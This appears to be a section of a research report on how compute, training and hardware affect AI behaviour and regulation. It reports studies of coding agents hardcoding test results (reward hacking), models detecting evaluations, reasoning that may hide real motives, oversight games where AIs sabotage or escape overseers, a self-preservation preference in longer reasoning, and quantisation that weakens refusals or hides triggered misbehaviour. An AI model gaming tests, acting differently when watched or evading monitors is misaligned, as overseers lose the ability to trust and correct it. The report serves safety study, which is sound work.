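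### Comparing the leading models

Most evidence about the most capable models comes from comparing finished products. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The best comparison within one model family suggests that this is due to the kind of training rather than to more compute.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave the same tasks to two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from example answers after pre-training, exploited flaws in 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of cases. R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, did so in 12 to 16 per cent. Reinforcement learning added little to R1-Zero's total compute, but the model's hacking rate was roughly twenty times as high as V3's. The models' post-training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.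 But the benchmark found the same pattern at all four developers that offered both kinds of model.

Other comparisons favour the stronger models. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. It also found that hacking depended heavily on the task. Three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test results directly into their programs in 22 to 44 per cent of ambiguous problems, whose tests rejected some reasonable solutions, but in at most 2.1 per cent of clear ones.

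*SpecBench* (2026) compared the scores of agents' programs on tests the agents could see with their scores on hidden tests of the same requirements. Stronger models had a smaller gap, though none eliminated it. Strong and weak models both did well on the visible tests, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the difference.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, draws no general conclusion about scale from differences between models, because companies train their models differently. One company may train its newest model specifically not to tamper with tests, while another gives its model much more reinforcement learning on code. According to the survey, tampering rates also depend on the prompts, the software around the model, and whether the model had a chance to inspect the tests.

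Autonomy also complicates these comparisons, because newer agents often work for longer and with more tools. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a 100-step task and a 63 per cent chance in a 1,000-step task. Incidents would rise sharply as tasks got longer, even though the model's behaviour at each step had not changed.

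### Consistent errors and random ones

A model that pursues the wrong goal consistently is a different kind of danger from one that fails erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance. Averaging many answers would bring the second model close to 10 but leave the first at 13. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

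One study tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The errors they still made were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.

As a model grows, its total error can fall while the share of that error that is random rises. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15, the total error halves, but the share that comes from variance rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Hägele and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained small transformers to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. As the transformers grew, they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

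Hägele and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would make control easier in one way, because a supervisor can compare several attempts and reject the outliers. In one test, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. This is much less useful for an agent that acts in the real world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged over many attempts.

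The result also depends on the tasks. Exam questions have right answers, so the training objective and the developer's intention largely match. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as models improve if the objective is badly specified. Reward hacking arises from badly specified objectives, so their findings give little reassurance about it.

Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size on how random the errors were. In Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 models, errors were more random when the models reasoned for longer. This remained true when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

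Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two everyday objects after reading irrelevant puzzles or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned at length on the questions with puzzles. On questions with five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 per cent in its shortest attempts to 30 per cent in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it did better on the questions with code when told to reason for longer.

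R1's large drop appeared only when the model chose how long to reason, not when Gema and colleagues set the length. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that the model is already confused. Similarly, Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets made most models' errors slightly less random. On standard arithmetic tests, models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

Gema and colleagues also asked the models questions about safety. Claude Sonnet 4's answers showed a stronger preference for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. Such answers don't show what a model would do, but they suggest that developers can't assume a model tested with short reasoning will behave the same way with long reasoning.

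### Recognising a test

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that the ability to detect tests grows as a power law of model size, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It measured this ability with a linear probe, which separates two kinds of prompt along a direction in the model's internal activity. The usual score for a probe, AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen prompt of one kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

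The study left out Alibaba's Qwen models on the suspicion that they had seen test material in training. Its appendix shows that they didn't follow the trend.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested Qwen again, with more sizes within each family. In six Qwen 2.5 models, the score rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the score fell steadily, from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test questions and found none.

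Information inside a model may have no effect on its behaviour. When Manek asked the models whether a prompt came from a test, the smallest Llama model did no better than chance, although it had the highest probe score of any model (0.873). The smallest Gemma model answered correctly 77 per cent of the time, and the largest 51 per cent.

Many models show awareness of tests, but it is doubtful that this awareness grows steadily with size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found probe scores above 0.7 in all six of its models, which ranged from 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. Bengio and colleagues say that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Larger models could explain the increase, but so could more reinforcement learning or training text that discusses AI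 testing.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A person or another model can check a reasoning model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that more reinforcement learning could weaken this safeguard. A model first learns to write from human text, which makes its reasoning readable. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep that reasoning readable, so it could drift away from ordinary language as developers use more compute at this stage. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could be worse, because the model might learn to hide its real reasons.

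On the other hand, language models can do complicated, many-step reasoning only by writing the steps down, so they can't easily leave out the steps they need to solve a problem.

Developers may also be able to train models to keep their reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) collects cases in which leading models' visible reasoning didn't match what they went on to do. It then trains models to include more information about their final output in their reasoning, without specifying which behaviour a monitor will look for. On three sets of tests, this helped monitors predict whether the models would behave safely. If the method works at larger scale, developers could use more reinforcement learning without necessarily losing readable reasoning.

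### Using models to supervise other models

Once models outperform people at a task, people will need help checking the models' work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people could consult an unreliable AI assistant on difficult questions. With its help, they did much better than either they or the assistant did alone.

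Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score, a type of rating also used in chess. They took the scores from a website where people choose between two models' answers. If two models are 400 points apart, people should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They had models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent.

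| Game | As general ability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a debate | judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Finding the traitor in the party game Mafia | both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Finding sabotage hidden in a program | both improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a role-playing exercise | overseers improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

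These success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps to check a stronger one still. Smaller gaps between models make each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each succeed 80 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds only 51 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, and the rates fell further when the gap between the first model and the strongest was larger.

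More compute for the overseer helps in all four games, which supports the hopeful view. But the opponent usually starts with such an advantage that oversight still fails most of the time. The games are also much simpler than real supervision. In the sabotage game, stronger models won more often because more of their sabotage worked, not because they hid it better. In the debates, both sides argued honestly against each other, while real systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

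### What a clean test would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of compute, a developer would need to train models with the same design, data mixture and recipe but different amounts of training compute. Most of the experiments on scale varied the number of parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text.

The experimenters would then train every model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same reward, which would have a flaw they had planted and understood. Larger models may learn faster, so after the same number of training steps, models of different sizes could be at different points on Gao and colleagues' curve. The experimenters should therefore measure both the reward and the true quality throughout training. They would also need to give each model the same tools, permissions, time to reason and supervision, and count misbehaviour per opportunity.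 Afterwards they could vary reinforcement learning, reasoning length and autonomy one at a time.

Such a test takes many trials when the misbehaviour is rare. Experimenters need about 2,300 independent trials of each model to tell a 1 per cent rate of misbehaviour from a 2 per cent rate with reasonable confidence. They should also repeat the training, because two runs of the same recipe can produce models that behave differently.

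Three models trained with a hundredth, a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the compute of a company's largest run would together use only about 1.1 per cent as much compute as that run. But if some kinds of hacking appear only above a certain level of ability, the small models could all pass and the largest one could still fail. The company would then have to include models that each take nearly as much compute to train as the product itself.

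## How optimising for hardware changes a model's behaviour

Two copies of a model with identical parameters can behave differently if they run on different chips or use different kernels or number formats. Engineers choose these mainly for speed and cost. The choice can change the output only because computers round almost every result, and the rounding errors depend on the chip and the software.

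### Why the order of addition matters

In ordinary arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) both equal 0.1. A computer using the standard 64-bit format gets 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The format keeps about 16 significant digits, but 10²⁰ + 0.1 has 22, so the computer rounds the sum to 10²⁰ and loses the 0.1 before it subtracts. In the second version, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1, so it doesn't round the 0.1 away.

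Language models usually run on shorter numbers, which lose small amounts much sooner. The most common format, BF16, has 16 bits, but only 7 of them store the digits after the leading 1, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same answer.

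Each layer of a language model adds up long lists of products. To save time, a kernel splits a long sum among many circuits and then combines the partial sums. The split can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests the kernel is handling, and a different split can change the last digit of the result.

Later layers carry the difference forward, so the model gives each possible next token a slightly different probability. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same question, "have" got 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64. The software chose the most likely token both times, so one answer continued from "know" and the other from "have". The model was then building on different text in each run, which could lead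 to different reasoning and different results.

Longer answers are more likely to change. If one token in 5,000 is close enough to a tie to change, a 500-token answer has about a 10 per cent chance of changing somewhere, and a 10,000-token answer has about an 86 per cent chance.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Many AI services let users set a "temperature", which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Most of the kernels that run a language model add in a fixed order, so repeating the same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same bits. In its 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejected a common explanation, that answers vary because a chip's parallel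 circuits finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of addition.

The company found that the main cause was batch size. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels split their sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's point that servers using CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

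Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers between operations) so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When it ran one prompt 1,000 times, the ordinary software produced 80 different answers and the new version produced the same answer every time. The new version was slower. A job that took 26 seconds with the ordinary software took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel, according to mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blogger's annotated extracts from the post.

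Other engineers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. At the time, deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models or guarantee identical results when a model was split across more than two GPUs. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

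Fixing the order of addition on one type of chip doesn't guarantee the same answer on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes a stricter method that produces identical bits on different types of GPU by using only multiply-and-add operations that follow a common standard.

### How far benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The software always picked the most likely token. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's scores on the AIME mathematics competition across the 12 configurations.

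| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 | 0 |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, with 10 bits for the digits instead of BF16's 7. The first two models are reasoning models, which write much longer answers and often have two nearly tied candidates for the next token. With BF16, the length of the first model's answers to the same question also varied across configurations, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

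The 9-point figure is large partly because this AIME test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each problem right, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points from chance alone. The configuration therefore seems to have affected the score much as a fresh random draw would, without making the model reliably better or worse. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation with BF16 was only about 1 point.

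Averaging over many answers also helped. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the first model's score varied across configurations by 0.37 points with BF16 and 0.74 points with the longer FP32 format, so FP32 no longer had an advantage. A single run at temperature zero is much less reliable, though many researchers use one because it takes little compute and is supposedly repeatable.

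Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues built a version that stores the parameters in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It was almost as consistent as full FP32 and used 34 per cent less memory.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Small rounding differences can do more damage when they interact with a programming error. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, and each needs its own optimisations. In August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traces the complaints to three separate faults and says it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

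The first fault misrouted requests. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

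The second fault came from a performance optimisation on the TPU servers. After a faulty configuration change on 25 August, the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Willison quotes a notice that also mentioned "lower intelligence" and trouble using tools during the 56.5 hours when the problem affected Claude Opus 4.1.

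The third fault is the clearest example of optimisation for hardware changing behaviour. Claude's software calculates the probability of each possible next token in BF16, but the TPU's vector circuits work natively in 32 bits, so the compiler converts some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a simplified example, suppose one step calculates the highest probability as 0.3012 in 32 bits, and the next step discards every token with a probability below that. If the next step holds the probabilities in BF16, 0.3012 rounds to 0.3008, and the step discards the most probable token.

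In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

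Before release, Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups of servers. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still be right. Evaluation scores also varied too much between runs to reveal a small decline. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use.

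Complaints about quality sometimes come from changes to a product rather than from the hardware or the software closest to it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a later set of complaints, which the company had resolved by April 2026, to three such changes and found that the software running the models was unaffected.

### When training and serving software don't match

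Rounding differences can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate answers with a program designed for fast serving, then use another to recalculate each token's probability and adjust the parameters. Both programs use the same parameters, but they don't calculate exactly the same probabilities.

Some serving programs use shorter numbers to save time. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that even when two programs both use BF16, one may round an intermediate result that the other keeps in 32 bits. Suppose a calculation adds 0.003 to 1, subtracts 1, and then multiplies by 100. A program that rounds to BF16 after the addition gets 0, while one that rounds only at the end gets about 0.3.

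The training method assumes that the model it is adjusting also wrote the answers. For an answer y, the mismatch is the ratio

w = π(y) / μ(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the training program gives to the whole answer and μ(y) is the probability from the serving program. Without rounding, w would be 1. If the training program gives every token a probability just 0.1 per cent higher, w reaches about 150 after 5,000 tokens. In practice the differences partly cancel, but w can still become very large or very small. Ignoring it biases the updates, while multiplying each update by w removes the bias but can make training slow and erratic.

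Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested how much the number format matters. They chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model could solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a sound training method should have brought its accuracy close to 100 per cent. With BF16 and GRPO, a common training method, accuracy peaked at 73 per cent in one software package and 84 per cent in another before collapsing. One correction they tried kept training stable but reached only 95 per cent. With FP16 and no complicated correction, accuracy reached 99 per cent.

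FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16 and made the mismatch between the training and serving programs about 24 times smaller. BF16 training was also stable when the serving program used FP32, but generating the answers then took almost three times as long. Qi and colleagues found a similar advantage for FP16 in a 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model. The benefit came from keeping the training and serving programs consistent, as switching the format didn't improve an already trained model. On AIME, the small model scored 29.9 per cent with BF16, 30.9 with FP16 and 28.4 with FP32, which are about the same given the size of the test.

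Developers had preferred BF16 because it covers a far wider range of numbers than FP16. FP16 can't store anything above about 65,500, and it rounds very small adjustments to zero unless the training program scales them up first. Qi and colleagues admit that these limits could cause problems in extremely large models.

It is still unclear whether changing the number format is enough to prevent collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that it was not enough in its own experiments and recommends adjusting the learning rate during training instead. Thinking Machines prevented a collapse in its tests by making the serving and training programs produce results that were identical to the last bit. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes a different problem with BF16. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so if training changes a parameter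 of that size by 0.000001, the change is lost when the computer rounds the result.

A collapse at least shows the developer that something is wrong, and Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before each collapse, so developers could watch for that growth. A smaller mismatch is easier to miss, and it can leave the developer with parameters that suit the training program better than the serving program that customers use.

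### Lower precision and refusals

People often make a finished model cheaper to run by quantising it, which means converting it from 16 bits per parameter to 8 or 4. Most check that the smaller copy still answers questions well, but fewer check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared copies of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. Eleven of the copies used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In seven of these, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the main measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. The worst case was a copy of Llama 3.2 1B. In all 16 copies with about 5 or more bits, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points, as rated by an AI judge. Relabelling a large sample with a second AI model did not change any of the main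 findings, but no people checked the labels.

A 4-bit copy of a model can refuse more often than the original. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and chose the main comparisons in advance. In one test, the standard 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 per cent of harmful requests, down from 45.0 per cent for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm. In a different test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful text 24.2 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

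Kadadekar had found that AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same Llama model refused 21 to 23 points less often. The two studies used different prompts and rounding methods, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Both found that Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, has little effect on refusals, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to how much a format changes them.

Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the judged outcome for 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the changes in opposite directions roughly cancelled out, so the overall rates barely moved. A single prompt that one copy refuses and another answers is therefore weak evidence that rounding has made a model less safe.

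To find out why the 4-bit copies did shift, Kaya replaced their rounding errors with random errors of the same size. The random errors moved the refusal rate by up to several points in either direction but had almost no effect on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and making them larger increased the shift almost in proportion. The shift therefore came from the particular pattern of errors, and nobody yet knows how to predict a pattern's effect without testing the copy. Kaya also cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that someone can design a model to behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation.

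*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7 per cent of harmful medical requests at 4 bits, compared with 37.3 per cent at 16 bits, although its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions fell by only 1.7 per cent. Refusal rates varied much more between models, from 10.2 to 74.9 per cent across the five tested at 16 bits, so the choice of model and how its developer trained it mattered more than the number of bits.

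### Silent hardware errors

A defective chip can produce a wrong result, beyond normal rounding error, without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Its effect depends on which bit changes. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 in BF16 gives about 0.504, which would hardly affect a model. Flipping the first bit of the exponent, which sets the number's size, gives about 1.7×10³⁸.

Large clusters encounter such errors regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites Meta's report that these errors caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training a Llama 3 model, or one every nine days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster ten times as large would have one about every 22 hours. Both figures exclude errors that went unnoticed.

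Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately introduced faults while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused brief jumps in the loss or filled the calculations with invalid values. Others left the parameters permanently different from those of a fault-free run. Altenbernd and colleagues largely prevented the damage by checking for suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when they found one. A small error that looks like ordinary noise could still get through. There is little evidence that such errors change a finished model's behaviour, but researchers have mostly studied their effect on training stability.

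### Testing the version that people use

An engineer could reasonably argue that most of these effects are small and that developers can test for and remove them. The evidence mostly supports this for rounding differences between ordinary 16-bit configurations. These differences change individual answers, but average results on large tests are similar, and a developer can make the answers identical by using perhaps a third more computing time. Identical answers can still be harmful, since a model can make the same mistake every time. But engineers investigating an incident would find it much easier to reproduce if they had recorded the chip, software and settings.

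The reply is weaker for 4-bit copies and faulty serving software, because these can change how a model behaves on average. Developers can test for such changes, but only on the affected version. A developer who evaluates a model at 16 bits on GPUs learns little about a fault that appears only on TPUs at certain batch sizes. To tell a refusal rate of 37.3 per cent from one of 30.7 per cent with reasonable confidence, a developer also needs about 800 prompts per version, or fewer if both versions get the same prompts and usually respond alike.

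The safest approach is to give the original and released versions the same prompts on the hardware customers will use, and to repeat the comparison after major changes to the kernels or compiler. An 8-bit copy can serve as a control, as in Kaya's study, to show how many answers change even when the overall rate doesn't. Chen and colleagues want designers to provide guarantees about a system's behaviour, but for now developers have to rely mainly on testing.

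A company that runs its own model can do all of this, but the developer of an open model can't, because anyone can download the parameters, convert them to 4 bits with a single command and share the result. The original safety tests then cover a model that many people never use, and only the people who make or use the smaller copies can test them.

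## What compute figures tell forecasters and regulators

Regulators can't test every copy of every model, so they need a way to decide which developers to watch. Several laws use training compute for this, partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Forecasters use the same figure to estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability. Both uses need a fairly steady relation between compute and ability, but better algorithms and data keep changing it.

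### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest of the main compute thresholds, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer also has to evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and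 impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

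New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will apply the same compute and revenue thresholds from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's page for the act (2026). The bill that rewrote it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

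Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that legislators first passed, which applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The rewrite replaced the spending test with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains, and no longer mentions distillation. A company that trains a small model on the outputs of someone else's frontier model could therefore stay well below 10²⁶ operations and have no duties under the Act.

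### Cheaper operations and fewer operations

Better chips lower the price of each operation, so more developers can afford to reach a compute threshold. A capability can also appear in models below the threshold as better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations it requires.

DeepSeek's figures for V3 give a starting price of about $16 million for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 340 trillion operations per second and a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, a dollar bought about 6×10¹⁷ operations. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, the price of that run halves about every 1.7 years. The table compares this decline with the effect of software progress at 3 and 10 times a year, both within the range of current estimates.

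| Years later | Price of a 10²⁵ FLOP run | FLOP for the same capability, software 3× a year | FLOP for the same capability, software 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $16 million | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | $11 million | 3.3×10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | $7.4 million | 1.1×10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 3 | $4.9 million | 3.7×10²³ | 10²² |

Software makes far more difference than chips. After two years, reaching the same capability, regardless of how many operations it takes, would cost about $800,000 at the slower rate of software progress and about $73,000 at the faster one. At the faster rate, it would need only 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly where the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

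DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B already fall on opposite sides of the European threshold for training compute, though they are of similar quality by DeepSeek's own tests. Among smaller training runs, Epoch AI points to OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

These prices cover only the final run, and the experiments behind it can cost several times as much. A small developer may also get less than the full software gain, because some improvements work best at large scale and others depend on data or expertise that the leading companies keep private. Epoch AI raises the concern that once leading models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will soon be able to train such models themselves. Suppose the first such model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would cost about $160 million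 at DeepSeek's prices. Under the table's assumptions, the cost would fall to $100,000 in about five years at the slower rate of software progress and in less than three years at the faster rate. A novice would still need the skill to train the model, but could instead download one that someone else had trained.

Cheaper chips bring more developers above a compute threshold, so a regulator with few staff might want to raise it, but better software lets capable models slip below it, which is a reason to lower it. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as example reasons. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes 10²⁵ as an "initial threshold" that should change over time. Neither passage specifies whether the threshold should be raised or lowered.

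How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs, which at fivefold growth a year would take it from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁷ in three years. If the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, and it would soon cover many ordinary models. The European and Californian laws mainly target the most advanced models. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

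### A cheap filter or a poor measure of risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is a good first filter, though they accept that it is an imperfect proxy for risk and don't think it should determine which safeguards a model needs. A developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and the amount of training text, before there is a finished system to test. Outsiders can check the figure, for instance against a cloud provider's records. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all AI developers from any requirements.

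Under the European rules, the developer of a model that crosses the compute threshold but isn't dangerous generally has to do some paperwork and testing, and can contest the classification. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious mistake. The Commission can add such a model to the regulated group, but only if somebody notices it.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. A good explanation would require forecasting which abilities appear at which scale, and such forecasts are still unreliable.

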